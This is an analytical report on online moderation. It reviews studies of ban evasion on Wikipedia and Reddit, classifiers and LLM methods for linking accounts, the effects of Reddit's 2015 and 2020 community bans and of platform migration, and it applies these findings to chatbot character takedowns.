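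## Banned authors who return under new accounts

A platform that deletes a character can also ban its author, but the author can then open another account. The most detailed evidence on how people do this comes from Wikipedia, which keeps public records of editors it has caught using more than one account. *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (Niverthi, Verma and Kumar, 2022) used those records for the first data-driven study of ban evasion.

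### Finding evaders in Wikipedia's records

Wikipedia's moderators investigate "sockpuppets", accounts whose owner also runs another account. When they confirm a case, they list all the accounts they have traced to that person. By March 2021 they had listed 19,395 groups of accounts. Researchers merged the groups that overlapped, which left 18,707.

Many people in these groups ran several accounts at once and weren't returning from a ban. To find those who were, the researchers compared the dates when accounts were opened and banned. They paired a banned account (the parent) with a later one (the child) if the child was the first account that person opened after the ban and none of the person's other accounts was banned in between. For example, if someone runs accounts A and B at the same time, loses A on 1 March and B on 10 March, and opens C on 12 March, only B and C form a pair.

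This produced 32,661 pairs. The researchers kept only the first pair in each group so that a few persistent people wouldn't dominate the results, which left 8,551 pairs. Groups with at least one pair therefore had nearly four on average. In every pair, Wikipedia had banned the child account too.

The researchers also needed comparison accounts that weren't evading a ban. They compared each parent with about 123 other misbehaving accounts that Wikipedia had banned within a week of the parent's ban and whose owners weren't known to have returned. They compared each child with about 42 harmless accounts opened within a day of it and, separately, with about 117 misbehaving accounts that were opened within a week of it and had no known parent.

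Matching accounts by date keeps changes in Wikipedia over the years from distorting the results, but it doesn't control for subject. The comparison account for an evader obsessed with one football club might belong to someone who had vandalised an article about chemistry.

### How the evaders behaved

The median parent account was active for 18 days and made 15 edits before its ban, compared with 4 hours and 3 edits for other banned accounts. Their owners also swore less and seldom chose obscene usernames. Perhaps people are more likely to come back if they have put more into the site. But moderators have almost nothing to recognise someone by after three edits, so some of the people counted as non-evaders may have returned unnoticed.

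The median new account opened 4 days and 20 hours after the original account was banned, though the gaps varied widely, with a standard deviation of 255 days. It was active for 3.5 days and made 6 edits, which was about twice the banned account's daily rate but 60% fewer edits in total. A typical first return therefore undid only part of the ban's effect.

On Wikipedia, 31.8% of the new accounts lasted longer than the banned accounts they replaced. The people behind them generally wrote in a milder, more impersonal way than the evaders whom Wikipedia caught sooner, and chose usernames less like their old ones. But they edited the pages they had worked on before slightly more than the other evaders did.

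All these figures describe evaders whom Wikipedia caught. The data exclude accounts that moderators still hadn't detected in March 2021, so child accounts probably last longer than 3.5 days on average, and more than 31.8% probably outlast their parent accounts. People who wait a year before returning are also harder to connect to their old accounts, so the typical gap may be longer than five days.

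### Telling an evader from a stranger

Banned accounts and the new accounts that replaced them wrote similar text. Niverthi and colleagues found that a banned account and its replacement shared, on average, 11.8% of the different words either had used, compared with 4.6% for banned accounts matched with unrelated misbehaving accounts. They also used BERT, an older language model, to turn each account's sentences into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning. The similarity of these lists, where 1 means identical, averaged 0.911 for banned accounts and their replacements and 0.832 for the mismatched pairs.

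Much of this similarity probably comes from subject matter, because people who edit the same article use the same words. The same kind of overlap score, applied to the pages two accounts had edited, was 0.12 for true pairs and 0.0001 for mismatched ones. A measure less tied to subject, based on how often people use categories of words such as pronouns and swear words, separated the groups much less clearly, with an average difference between accounts of 0.035 in true pairs and 0.039 in mismatched ones.

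The researchers then trained logistic regression classifiers, simple programs that combine clues into a score for each account. They left out usernames because evaders can easily change them.

| Question for the program | Non-evaders per evader in the test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Will the owner of this banned account return? | 120 | 0.78 |
| Does this new account, after three edits, belong to a banned person? | 57 | 0.85 |
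| Does this misbehaving account belong to a banned person? | 15 | 0.90 |

AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that the program gives a randomly chosen evader a higher score than a randomly chosen non-evader. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect program scores 1. On misbehaving accounts, the program did as well with evaders whose new accounts had outlasted their banned ones (0.91) as with those whose accounts hadn't (0.90). Milder language may have helped the longer-lasting evaders avoid human moderators for a while, but it didn't make them harder for the program to detect.

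In a further test, the program had to find a known child's parent among about 50 recently banned accounts. Its mean reciprocal rank (MRR) was 0.97. The MRR is the average score over all the children, where ranking the true parent first scores 1, second 1/2, third 1/3 and so on. An MRR of 0.97 means the program ranked the true parent first at least 93% of the time. But the true parent was always on the list, and a working platform would have far more than 50 candidates.

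### Why most alarms would be false

A high AUC doesn't mean that most of the accounts a program flags are evaders. That depends on the base rate π, the share of all accounts that really belong to evaders. If the program catches a share T of the evaders and wrongly flags a share F of everyone else, its precision, the share of flagged accounts that are really evaders, is:

precision = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

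If the scores of evaders and other users follow bell curves of the same width, a program with an AUC of 0.85 might catch 57% of evaders while flagging 10% of other users. The test of new accounts had 57 harmless accounts for every evader. At that ratio, a batch with 1,000 evaders would include 57,000 harmless accounts. The program would flag 570 evaders and 5,700 harmless accounts, so 91% of its flags would be wrong. If only one new account in a thousand belonged to an evader, the program would flag about 175 harmless accounts for every evader it caught. The AUC would still be 0.85, because it doesn't depend on the size of either group.

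Moderators could act only on higher scores. Under the same assumption, a program that flagged only 1% of innocent users would catch about a fifth of the evaders. At the test's ratio of 57 innocent users to each evader, three-quarters of the users it flagged would still be innocent.

A working site would also have more chances to raise false alarms. The test compared each new account with one particular parent, but a platform that doesn't know whom it is looking for would have to compare each new account with every account it has banned.

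The program is more useful when moderators are already reviewing an account for misbehavior. Evaders are more common among such accounts, and a wrong match does less harm if the account has broken the rules anyway. Even then, Niverthi and colleagues advise moderators not to punish anyone purely on suspicion of evasion.

### What Reddit's figures show

The Wikipedia study doesn't report the share of banned users who return, and it can't be calculated from the study's counts. Dividing the 8,551 parents by the sum of those parents and the 55,027 non-evading banned accounts gives 13%. But the researchers had filtered a list of more than 1.3 million banned accounts down to those 55,027, and some of the 55,027 accounts' owners may have returned undetected.

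Reddit has published the number of accounts it penalised for ban evasion each quarter. Reddit's *Q3 2024 Safety & Security Report* (2025) and earlier reports in the series include these figures:

| Quarter | Reports of ban evasion | Accounts penalised |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2021 | 21,033 | 104,307 |
| April–June 2022 | 24,595 | 169,343 |
| April–June 2023 | 17,127 | 266,044 |
| January–March 2024 | 15,215 | 367,959 |
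| July–September 2024 | 14,555 | 186,739 |

The number of penalties more than tripled in under three years and then halved in six months. Reddit changed its counting method in 2023, but that doesn't explain the rise, because the old and new methods give nearly the same total for the first quarter of that year (219,376 and 217,634). Stricter enforcement explains at least some of it. According to Hypebeast's *Reddit Says It's Banning More Users Who Post Harmful Content*, permanent suspensions rose 200% in 2022, and Reddit attributed this partly to expanded enforcement against ban evasion. Reddit didn't explain the later fall. Fewer people may have been evading bans, or Reddit may have been catching fewer of them.

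These figures also don't give a rate of return. They count accounts, so one persistent person may appear many times, and Reddit doesn't compare them with the number of people it banned. They are better evidence of who finds evaders. Reddit penalised about 13 accounts for every report it received in the third quarter of 2024, so its own systems must have found most of them. Niverthi and colleagues cite a 2020 Reddit estimate that moderators identify only 10% of evaders. The true share is presumably lower, because Reddit can't count evaders it hasn't found itself.

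In research Reddit described in 2024, moderators named stopping ban evaders and spammers as their top need. Reddit was by then offering them a filter that holds back posts from suspected evaders. In January 2023, during a trial, Reddit put the filter's accuracy at around 80%, and that July it reported that moderators were keeping out 92% of what the filter caught. The 92% doesn't exactly measure how often the filter identified evaders correctly, because some of those posts may have broken a forum's rules whoever wrote them. The filter was also catching less than during the trial, about 5,500 items a week compared with at least 17,500, so Reddit may have made it more cautious.

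Reddit also wrote that ban evaders rarely behave better when they return and often behave worse. It gave no numbers, and it is least likely to notice those who return and cause no trouble.

Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* reports that in 2026 Reddit was using language models to look for suspicious activity as soon as an account is created. Reddit has also clarified that its rules forbid using scripts or AI agents to create accounts in bulk. Reddit's summary of its enforcement in the second half of 2025 has no figure for ban evasion.

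### Linking accounts with language models

Newer language models can match people far better than Niverthi and colleagues' programs could. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) ran a test that resembles linking an abandoned account to a new one. They split the comment histories of 5,000 Reddit users with long histories into an earlier and a later part, discarding a year of comments in between. Then they mixed the later parts with those of 5,000 other people and tried to match each earlier part to the later part from the same user.

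The software first used a language model to discard comments that revealed nothing about their author. Another model summarised the rest as a list of lasting traits, such as a home town, a profession or an unusual pet. A search program then picked the 15 most similar candidates, which included the true match about 80% of the time, and a language model chose the best of them. Another model compared the proposed matches with one another and ranked them by plausibility, so the researchers could keep only the most convincing.

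At 99% precision, the software correctly matched a third of the users. An older method, which compared only the forums people had posted in, matched almost nobody even at 90% precision. Lermen and colleagues estimate that with a million candidates their method would match about 35% of users at 90% precision, though they call this a coarse extrapolation.

The people in this test had no reason to disguise themselves. Each had at least 100 comments both before and after the gap, all from one account, with no ban in between. A ban evader may be trying to look like someone else, and the platform would like to catch them long before they have posted 100 comments.

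Every user in the main test also had a true match. For cases where many users have none, Lermen and colleagues extend the precision formula to include returning users whom the software links to the wrong old account. If W is their share of all returning users, then:

precision = πT / (πT + πW + (1 − π)F)

Using this formula, they report that simpler versions of their method would still match at least 9% of users, with 90% of those matches correct, even if only one user in 10,000 had a match. That is hard to accept because the software would have to wrongly match at most about one in a million users who have no second account, and the test included only about 5,000 such users. Even if the software made no mistakes on those 5,000, its true error rate could be as high as 3 in 5,000, and then more than 98% of its matches would be false.

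Raszewski and De Kock (2025), in *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning*, worked with much shorter texts, the notes in which Wikipedia editors describe their edits. They studied sockpuppets, accounts that one person runs at the same time. They distinguish this from ban evasion, but the matching problem is similar. Earlier programs learned how sockpuppets write in general, while Raszewski and De Kock trained a separate model for each investigation so that it could learn one person's habits.

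A single investigation contains too little text to train a model from scratch, so each investigation's model starts as a copy of a shared one. To prepare the shared model, the researchers trained a copy on one investigation, moved the shared model slightly towards that copy, and repeated this with thousands of other investigations. Each step changes the shared model's settings from θ to θ + ε(θ′ − θ), where θ′ stands for the trained copy's settings and ε is a small number. The shared model gradually becomes a good starting point for learning any new person's habits from a few examples.

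This made the predictions significantly more precise than those of a model trained on all the investigations together. But the researchers aimed for only two innocent edits for each guilty one, because they couldn't estimate the true ratio and thought it would be too extreme to learn from. Precision would therefore be lower on a live site. They also warn that authors can easily evade the usual tests of style by deliberately changing how they write. Niverthi and colleagues' data predate ChatGPT, and an evader can now ask a chatbot to rewrite a greeting in a different voice.

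### What carries over to character authors

Most of the character authors in the news had not been banned. Character.AI suspended the account behind the Jennifer Crecente character but not the one behind the Adam Lanza characters. Removing content and banning its author are separate penalties on other platforms too, as Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report* shows. When an author reuploads a character from the same account, both characters carry the same username, so the platform doesn't need software to link accounts. It only has to check what the author posts after a takedown, which is far easier than any task in these studies.

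An author whose character is taken down but whose account stays open is most like a Wikipedia editor whose temporary block has expired. *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (2019) reports that only 47.7% of blocked users were not blocked again, and that group includes people who simply left. The rest offended again. This figure can't be used as an estimate for characters, because it covers any breach of the rules and a takedown is a milder penalty than a block. Still, it suggests that platforms should expect repeat offences from authors whose accounts they leave open.

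If the platform does ban the author, it has some of their writing to compare with new accounts. Kieserman and colleagues' collection averaged 17 characters per creator, and so at least 17 greetings, while Raszewski and De Kock needed only ten samples from a person's main account. But most characters are so short that a typical author leaves much less text than the 100 comments Lermen and colleagues required.

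Their method is also poorly suited to character text, because it depends on what people reveal about themselves. In her greeting, Dr. Holt says she is a psychiatrist, which is true of the character but probably not of the author. An author's own chats might contain more personal details, but the platform would have to search private conversations to use them.

On a character platform, similar subjects are weaker evidence that two accounts belong to one person than they are on Wikipedia. Two accounts that keep editing the same obscure Wikipedia article may well belong to one person, but four different users made characters of Sewell Setzer. Software that relied on subject matter might treat those four users as one person, or attribute a newcomer's psychiatrist character to the banned user who made Dr. Holt. Comparing the new character's definition with the removed one would be a better test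 if the author reused the text.

A ban can still reduce exposure when the platform fails to recognise a returning author, because the new account starts without the old one's followers. A popular author would lose many followers this way, but most authors have few.

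## What banning whole communities did on the same platform

Reddit consists of forums that users create and run. When the company closes one for breaking its rules, the members keep their accounts, just as a character's author and users usually do after a takedown. Anyone with an archive of public comments can see what the members write next. Outside researchers can't follow the users of a deleted character this way because those users' chats are private.

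Three teams studied communities banned in 2015 and 2020. All three found less hateful writing afterwards, with estimates of the decrease ranging from 4% to 91%.

### The 2015 closures

In the summer of 2015, Reddit closed r/fatpeoplehate, whose 150,000 subscribers ridiculed photographs of overweight people, and r/CoonTown, a racist forum with more than 20,000 subscribers. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) followed every account that had posted at least five times in either forum, 22,211 from r/fatpeoplehate and 3,347 from r/CoonTown. They paired each account with one of similar age, post count and "karma" (the total score other users had given its comments). The matched accounts had posted in other forums that the members used, but not in the closed ones.

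Members of both communities were more likely to stop posting after the closures than the accounts they were matched with. Among r/fatpeoplehate accounts, 21% stopped, compared with 10% of their matches. For r/CoonTown, the figures were 19% and 16%, but its members were also more likely to have deleted their accounts (21% against 13%).

To measure hate speech, the researchers had software pick the 100 words that best distinguished each forum from Reddit as a whole. They then read examples of each word in use and kept only those that people used mainly for hate, 18 for r/fatpeoplehate and 23 for r/CoonTown. They estimated the effect of the closures by difference-in-differences:

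effect = (members after − members before) − (matches after − matches before)

Subtracting the change among the matches removes the effects of anything that influenced all of Reddit that summer, such as a July protest in which moderators shut down more than 2,000 forums.

Before the closure, r/CoonTown's members used about 40 more hate words per 10,000 than their matches did. Afterwards they used about 8 more, so the gap shrank by 81%. For r/fatpeoplehate it shrank by 91%. With the unfiltered lists of 100 words, the gap shrank by 59% for r/CoonTown and 82% for r/fatpeoplehate, so the paper's headline figure of "at least 80%" depends on the choice of list.

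These figures include what members had written inside the closed forums. Suppose someone writes 50 comments a month in r/fatpeoplehate, with five slurs, and 50 elsewhere, with one. After the closure, they still write 50 comments a month elsewhere, with one slur. Their rate drops from six slurs per 100 comments to two, although they haven't changed how they write anywhere.

Something like this probably explains most of the fall. Chandrasekharan and colleagues also looked at other forums where members at least doubled their posting after the closures (1,201 for r/fatpeoplehate and 275 for r/CoonTown). Hate speech in these forums did not change significantly, either among the arriving members or among the people already there. So the members mostly didn't take their hate speech to other forums, though they didn't become more polite there either. This still reduces people's exposure to hate speech,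 because in the example five slurs a month disappear from Reddit. However, the analysis covered only forums that members had used before the closures, so it would have missed a copy of a banned forum set up afterwards.

### The 2020 closures

On 29 June 2020 Reddit banned hateful content and closed about 2,000 forums. They included r/The_Donald, which supported Donald Trump and had 790,000 subscribers, and the left-wing r/ChapoTrapHouse. Only about 200 of the forums had more than 10 daily active users, according to The Next Web's *Reddit bans r/The_Donald and 2000 other hateful subreddits* (2020).

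In *The Great Ban*, Cima, Trujillo and colleagues (2024) followed 16,828 regulars of the 15 most popular closed forums, defined as people who had commented there at least once a month from December 2019 to March 2020. The researchers compared only the regulars' comments elsewhere on Reddit, in the seven months before the closures and the seven months after. A program called Detoxify scored each comment's toxicity from 0 to 1.

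In those later seven months, 15.6% of the regulars who had also used other forums wrote nothing. They had been more toxic than the people who stayed. Among those who stayed, median toxicity fell from 0.137 to 0.128, or 6.6%.

The toxicity scores of 5% of users rose by more than 0.1, which is 73% of the whole group's median. The paper describes this as a rise of more than 70% from those users' own earlier levels, but someone who went from 0.30 to 0.41 would be counted with a rise of only 37%.

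The study had no control group, so the researchers added one in a follow-up, *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (Cima, Tessa and colleagues, 2024). The control group was about 17,000 users of three large forums, r/AskReddit, r/worldnews and r/politics. Only about 2% of them left, and the group's toxicity barely changed. Among regulars of the banned communities who stayed, the estimated fall in toxicity was 4.1% instead of 6.6%, mainly because the follow-up used means rather than medians.

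The follow-up also found that only 16% of the remaining regulars became both more toxic and more active, which makes the users who got worse seem less important.

In *Can hate speech be banned online?*, Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026) studied the same closures using nearly every public Reddit comment from 2020, about 2.16 billion. They identified 112 of the closed forums and 189,950 people who had commented in at least one of them between January and March. They left out everything written inside the closed forums. They defined "core users" as those who were in the top quarter by share of comments made in the closed forums and had written at least 50 comments in total.

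Anyone chosen for what they did in January and still around in December is likely to be an unusually keen commenter. To correct for this, Di Lizia and Shevchenko picked "placebo" forums, similar in size to the closed ones, that Reddit had left open. They selected these forums' users in the same way, so subtracting the change among them from the change among the closed forums' users leaves the effect of the closures.

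Core users commented more on the rest of Reddit after losing their forums. The increase is given as 10% in the paper's introduction but about 5% in its results section. All of it came from left-wing core users, who commented about 15% more, while right-wing core users' commenting didn't change.

Former members also used 0.384 fewer slurs per 1,000 comments. Di Lizia and Shevchenko report this as a fall of about 20%, but they divide by the average for all Reddit users, 1.86 slurs per 1,000 comments. Former members' own rate was 3.81, so it fell by only about 10%. A second statistical method in the paper's appendix gives a fall of 8%.

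The fall was nearly as large when Di Lizia and Shevchenko compared former members with others commenting under the same post. So most of it came from former members changing how they wrote rather than moving to gentler discussions.

### Looking for re-created forums

Reddit has hundreds of thousands of forums, too many to search for copies by hand. Di Lizia and Shevchenko reasoned that if former members had regrouped somewhere, they would be replying to one another there. Using every comment outside the closed forums, they compared how often former members and other users replied to former members each week. A copy would cause a lasting rise in the former members' rate, whatever the new forum was called.

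The rate jumped in the week after the closures, probably because people were discussing the ban, and then returned to its earlier trend. That trend was downward all year because some former members quit Reddit every week and no one could replace them.

This test works well for detecting a large regrouping but could easily miss a small one. The 189,950 former members include people who had commented in a closed forum once, so a few hundred regulars meeting in a new forum would hardly affect the average. The test would also miss a copy that attracted mostly new people, or a private one, because the archive contains no private forums.

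After the 2015 closures, people tried to rebuild by setting up forums such as r/fatpeoplehate1, r/fatpeoplehate2 and r/wedislikefatpeople. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found that these either died out within weeks or were closed by Reddit. In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, the company said it had closed nearly 7,000 forums within about two months of the June 2020 rule change, "including ban evading subreddits", but it didn't say how many were copies. According to Engadget's *Reddit has banned nearly 7,000 hateful subreddits since June 29th*, 76% of the closed forums had fewer than 10 subscribers. Copies are therefore absent from Di Lizia and Shevchenko's data partly because Reddit closed them.

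In 2017, Reddit closed r/Incels, a forum for men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships. A successor, r/Braincels, then became popular and lasted until October 2019. Russo, Styzcen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?*, collected 2.8 million comments from r/Braincels.

### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Users followed | Measure | Comments in closed forums | Control group | Change |
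|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chandrasekharan and colleagues | At least five posts in a closed forum | Hate words typical of that forum | Counted | Matched users of similar forums | −81% and −91% |
| Cima and colleagues, first study | Commented in a closed forum every month | Median toxicity score | Left out | None | −6.6% |
| Cima and colleagues, follow-up | The same people | Mean toxicity score | Left out | Users of three large forums | −4.1% |
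| Di Lizia and Shevchenko | Commented in a closed forum at least once | Slurs per comment | Left out | Nearly everyone else on Reddit | −20%, or about −10% from their own earlier rate |

The studies differ most in whether they count comments in the closed forums. The 2015 study counted them, but Cima and colleagues compared only comments made elsewhere. Di Lizia and Shevchenko write that neither of these earlier teams left the closed forums out, which is true only of the 2015 study. Both approaches are legitimate because they answer different questions. Counting the closed forums shows how much hate speech the members produced in total, which is closer to exposure, while leaving them out shows whether the members changed how they wrote elsewhere.

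The measures also respond to different things. The 2015 lists contain words typical of two forums, so they would show a large fall if people simply stopped talking about fat people. Swearing raises toxicity scores sharply. Di Lizia and Shevchenko cite a tweet that used an expletive and called a politician an imbecile. It contained no slur but scored 0.99 out of 1 on a similar program. Someone who gave up slurs but kept swearing would do well on Di Lizia and Shevchenko's measure and show little improvement on Cima and colleagues'. Counting slurs, however, misses hatred expressed in ordinary words or new code words.

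### Whether the members left Reddit

Cima and colleagues found that 15.6% of regulars left, compared with 2% of the control group. Di Lizia and Shevchenko found no visible difference between former members and everyone else. Even among core users, the weekly rate of leaving stayed within half a percentage point of the control group's.

The two teams followed different people, and someone who comments in a forum every month loses more when it closes than someone who once dropped in to argue. The share of regulars who left also varied by forum. About 24% of r/The_Donald's regulars stopped commenting on Reddit, but only 10% of r/ChapoTrapHouse's did. In *The Big Ban Theory*, a collection of data on 25 interventions, Cerulli, Cima and colleagues (2026) counted 6,743 r/ChapoTrapHouse members who were active elsewhere on Reddit in the three months before the ban and 6,324 in the three months after.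 The number of comments they wrote there hardly changed.

The two control groups also bias the comparisons in opposite directions. Before the closures, the control users in Cima and colleagues' follow-up had written an average of 1,091 comments outside their three forums, while the regulars had written 498 outside theirs. Heavy commenters seldom quit, so 2% is probably too low a benchmark. Di Lizia and Shevchenko's control group includes millions of casual users who come and go, which makes any extra departures among former members harder to see. A gap of half a point is also easy to overlook in a chart of weekly departures, but over 26 weeks it would add up to 13 points if it lasted.

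The closures probably led more regulars of some forums to leave, though the increase was probably smaller than the 14-point gap in the follow-up, and most members stayed. Some who seem to have left may have opened new accounts.

The teams also seem to disagree about how much the members commented. Di Lizia and Shevchenko found an increase, but they counted only the weeks in which a person commented at all, so people who left don't affect it. In the follow-up, the regulars' comments elsewhere fell to 68% of their earlier number, a slightly bigger drop than the control group's, to 72%. *Beyond Trial-and-Error* (2024) describes an earlier study of the same closures in which the most active users tended to comment less. Dividing the follow-up's totals by the number of users still active gives a fall from 498 comments per person to 401 for the regulars (20%) and from 1,091 to 804 for the control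 group (26%). By that measure, the regulars who stayed cut back less than other users did, unless the ones who left had been unusually quiet.

### Why closing forums may have worked

One explanation is that closing a forum breaks up a group. Di Lizia and Shevchenko's reply test is consistent with this, since former members didn't start talking to each other more elsewhere. Russo and colleagues found further evidence in r/exredpill, a forum for people trying to leave anti-feminist movements. They forecast its activity from 48 comparable forums. Activity rose 88% above the forecast after Reddit closed the anti-feminist forum r/Braincels, and 65% above it after Reddit closed another, r/MGTOW.

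Reddit had earlier "quarantined" both forums, keeping them open but hiding them from search and recommendations and showing visitors a warning. Russo and colleagues found little evidence that this sent people to r/exredpill. Reddit expresses the same disapproval with a quarantine as with a ban, but a quarantine leaves the group together, so losing the group, rather than Reddit's disapproval, may have made some members reconsider.

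A second explanation is that people copy the manners of the places they spend time in. Former members had used about two and a half times as many slurs per comment inside the closed forums as outside them. After the closures, their use of slurs elsewhere fell gradually for about 10 weeks, which is consistent with a fading habit. Right-wing and left-wing users each cut back most on the types of slur they had seen most in their old forums. For right-wing users these were antisemitic, homophobic and transphobic slurs, and for left-wing users they were misogynistic ones.

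People who had spent little time in the closed forums cut their use of slurs about as much as people who had spent most of their time there. Di Lizia and Shevchenko take this to mean that any exposure to such a forum is enough to affect how someone writes. But a habit learned from others should be stronger in people who had more contact with them, so something else may have caused part of the drop in slurs.

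The evidence that members rewarded each other for toxicity is also weak. Cima and colleagues' follow-up found that more toxic comments scored very slightly higher inside the closed forums and very slightly lower outside them, but neither correlation was statistically significant.

The third explanation is that Reddit closed copies of the banned forums before they could attract many users. The history of r/Braincels suggests that this was essential. Chandrasekharan and colleagues add that these closures may have made moderators of other forums stricter, because they feared their own forums would be next.

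### Whether this applies to characters

People visit a forum because other people are there. Anyone who wants to rebuild r/fatpeoplehate has to get thousands of people to move at about the same time, and Reddit only has to close the copy before they arrive. A chatbot character's users don't need each other, because the model writes the other half of the conversation. If someone reuploads Dr. Maren Holt, the copy works as well as the original even for its first user. Fans of characters do meet on Discord and Reddit, where they can share links to copies, but their chats don't depend on those groups, so a takedown has almost no group to break up.

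The influence of group norms is also mostly missing from character chats. Members of a hateful forum see other people use slurs and get upvotes for it. In a character chat, no other people are present, and any encouragement comes from the model, which a takedown doesn't change. A user who moves from a villain to an ordinary character should get safer replies because the character is different, not because the user has learned better norms.

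Another difference is that the Reddit studies measured what members wrote to other people, while the main danger with characters is what the model writes to the user. Someone who is just as lonely or suicidal after a takedown may still be better off if the next character responds well. Neither a toxicity score nor a list of slurs would detect Dr. Holt's claim to have a medical licence.

Closing copies quickly could work for characters, because it depends on the company, not on how users relate to each other. But copies were easier to find on Reddit, because a copied forum needs a name that old members will recognise, such as r/fatpeoplehate2, and moderators can find it as easily as members can. Character.AI would have to find a copy among the hundreds of thousands of new characters created each day.

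A chatbot platform would also have to act faster than Reddit. A copied forum does very little harm if Reddit closes it while it has 10 members, but a copied character can give someone dangerous advice in its first conversation.

Scale is another difference. Reddit closed 2,000 forums in one day, so members looking for a similar one often found that it was gone too. Apart from the Warner and Disney removals, the known character takedowns were much smaller, and similar characters often stayed up.

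### What a reuploaded character loses

A reuploaded character starts without the original's place in search results, its users' chat histories and its popularity count. Losing these makes it harder for the copy to regain the old audience, even though removing a character doesn't scatter a group. Nobody has measured how much any of these losses matters for characters.

The closest evidence on search comes from Reddit's quarantines. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) cites research in which quarantined forums recruited substantially fewer new members, but existing members barely changed their behaviour. Russo and colleagues, summarising the same field, call the effect on recruitment "often modest". Copland (2020), in *Reddit quarantined*, studied two quarantined forums and found that they contained as much hateful material as before, though many users left for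 less regulated sites.

Quarantines have had very different effects on regulars. Cerulli and colleagues' data cover people who had posted at least 10 times in a forum in the three months before a quarantine. In r/Braincels, the number still posting in the next three months fell by 68%, from 7,414 to 2,397. In r/The_Donald it fell by 24%, but forums routinely lose regulars without a quarantine. r/science lost 25% over a similar period in 2022.

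If characters work the same way, a copy that loses its place in search results mainly loses new users. That would matter a great deal for a character that people find by browsing and much less for one with a loyal following. The loss should be larger than in a quarantine, though, because a quarantined forum keeps its address while a reuploaded character gets a new one, so even loyal users would have to look for it.

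Losing chat history, by contrast, affects loyal users most and doesn't affect someone who wants a single answer about how to get a weapon. Someone who has talked to Dr. Holt every night for six months can't simply resume with a copy, which has the same greeting but doesn't know their name. They could paste in a summary of the old chats if they had saved them, or they might decide that starting again isn't worth it.

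This also means a takedown is hardest on the people most attached to a character, some of whom may be the most vulnerable. The Reddit studies can't show how these users would react. Forum members lost a place to talk but could still find the same people elsewhere, while a user who loses a character may feel they have lost a companion.

A popularity count helps people choose between characters that look alike. A search for "psychiatrist" might show one character with two million chats and Dr. Holt's copy with none, and most people would probably try the popular one. The count matters less for a character such as Adam Lanza, whom people search for by name.

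## Users and characters that move to other services

Removing a character from Character.AI does not affect copies on JanitorAI, Chai or other services. A rival service may allow a copy to stay, and the character's author can send fans straight to it, whereas an author who reposts the character on the same platform has to rebuild its audience under the same rules that the original was removed for breaking.

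### Displacement and its opposite

Criminologists have long asked whether cameras, locks and patrols prevent crime or displace it. Displaced crime can move to another place, time, target or method. The opposite is *diffusion of benefits*, when an intervention also reduces crime in places it didn't target. For example, burglars may avoid the streets around a camera scheme because they don't know where its coverage ends.

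Both terms compare what happened elsewhere with what would have happened there without the intervention. For a character takedown:

net reduction = conversations stopped − (conversations elsewhere − conversations there would have been elsewhere without the takedown)

Suppose the Dr. Maren Holt character had 10,000 conversations a month, and in the month after its removal, conversations with all other psychiatrist characters rose from 40,000 to 43,000. If they would have risen to 42,000 without the takedown, it displaced 1,000 conversations and prevented 9,000. If they would have risen to 44,000, the takedown prevented 11,000 conversations, including 1,000 with other characters, perhaps because their authors heard about the removal and stopped claiming medical licences.

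*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder or riskier. Across 574 observations of possible side effects, displacement appeared in 26% and diffusion of benefits in 27%. These percentages are shares of observations, so they don't show how much crime moved. In the 13 evaluations that allowed a comparison, displacement to nearby areas tended to be smaller than the crime reduction in the target area.

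Characters that a platform removes won't necessarily all reappear elsewhere. But an author can move a character more easily than a burglar can learn the streets of a new neighbourhood, because the author only has to paste some text into another website. Studies of online bans are therefore a closer guide than studies of burglary.

### Two communities that left Reddit

The Reddit studies of users who stayed couldn't track those who left. In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) followed two communities that moved from Reddit to their own websites. The moderators of r/The_Donald had already set up thedonald.win and advertised it in pinned posts when Reddit stopped most members from posting in February 2020. After Reddit closed r/Incels in November 2017, its members used Discord to organise their move to incels.co.

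The researchers collected more than 6 million posts from the 120 days before and after each move. To measure the change, they fitted this equation to each daily figure:

y = α₀ + β₀t + αi + βit

Here t is the day, counted from the move, and i is 0 before the move and 1 after it. The equation describes one straight line for the days before the move and another for the days after. α is the size of the jump between the lines, and β is the change in slope. The researchers left out the 15 days on either side of the move, when people were registering new usernames in bulk.

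Both communities shrank when they moved. Daily posts fell by 55% of their earlier average for r/The_Donald and by 73% for r/Incels. Newcomers to the incel community dropped from about 225 a day to about 10, based on fitted trend lines.

The totals for the whole 120 days look quite different:

| | r/The_Donald | thedonald.win | r/Incels | incels.co |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who posted | 80,002 | 38,510 | 18,088 | 2,270 |
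| Posts and comments | 2.95 million | 2.67 million | 358,000 | 411,000 |
| Per person | 37 | 69 | 20 | 181 |

The number of people posting fell by half in one community and by seven-eighths in the other, but the number of posts hardly fell. This is consistent with the equation, because posting dropped sharply at the move and then recovered. After four months, daily posting on Incels.co was close to r/Incels' final level, though still about a third below where the forum's earlier growth would have taken it. On thedonald.win, much of the recovery came after the murder of George Floyd in May 2020. The archive of Reddit posts also has gaps, so the apparent increase for the incels may not be real.

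The people who moved had been unusually active on Reddit, which explains why posts per person rose. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues matched 8,651 r/The_Donald members and 286 r/Incels members by username and found that they typically posted 43% and 31% less, respectively, after moving. The most active quarter cut their posting by about three quarters, while the least active posted more. The researchers take this as a sign that the move didn't make the most dedicated members more active. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people selected for being unusually active over four months tend to post less in the next four, with or without a ban.

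The study also doesn't count the incels who stayed on Reddit in r/Braincels, so the whole community shrank less than the figures for incels.co suggest.

### Whether the remainder became more extreme

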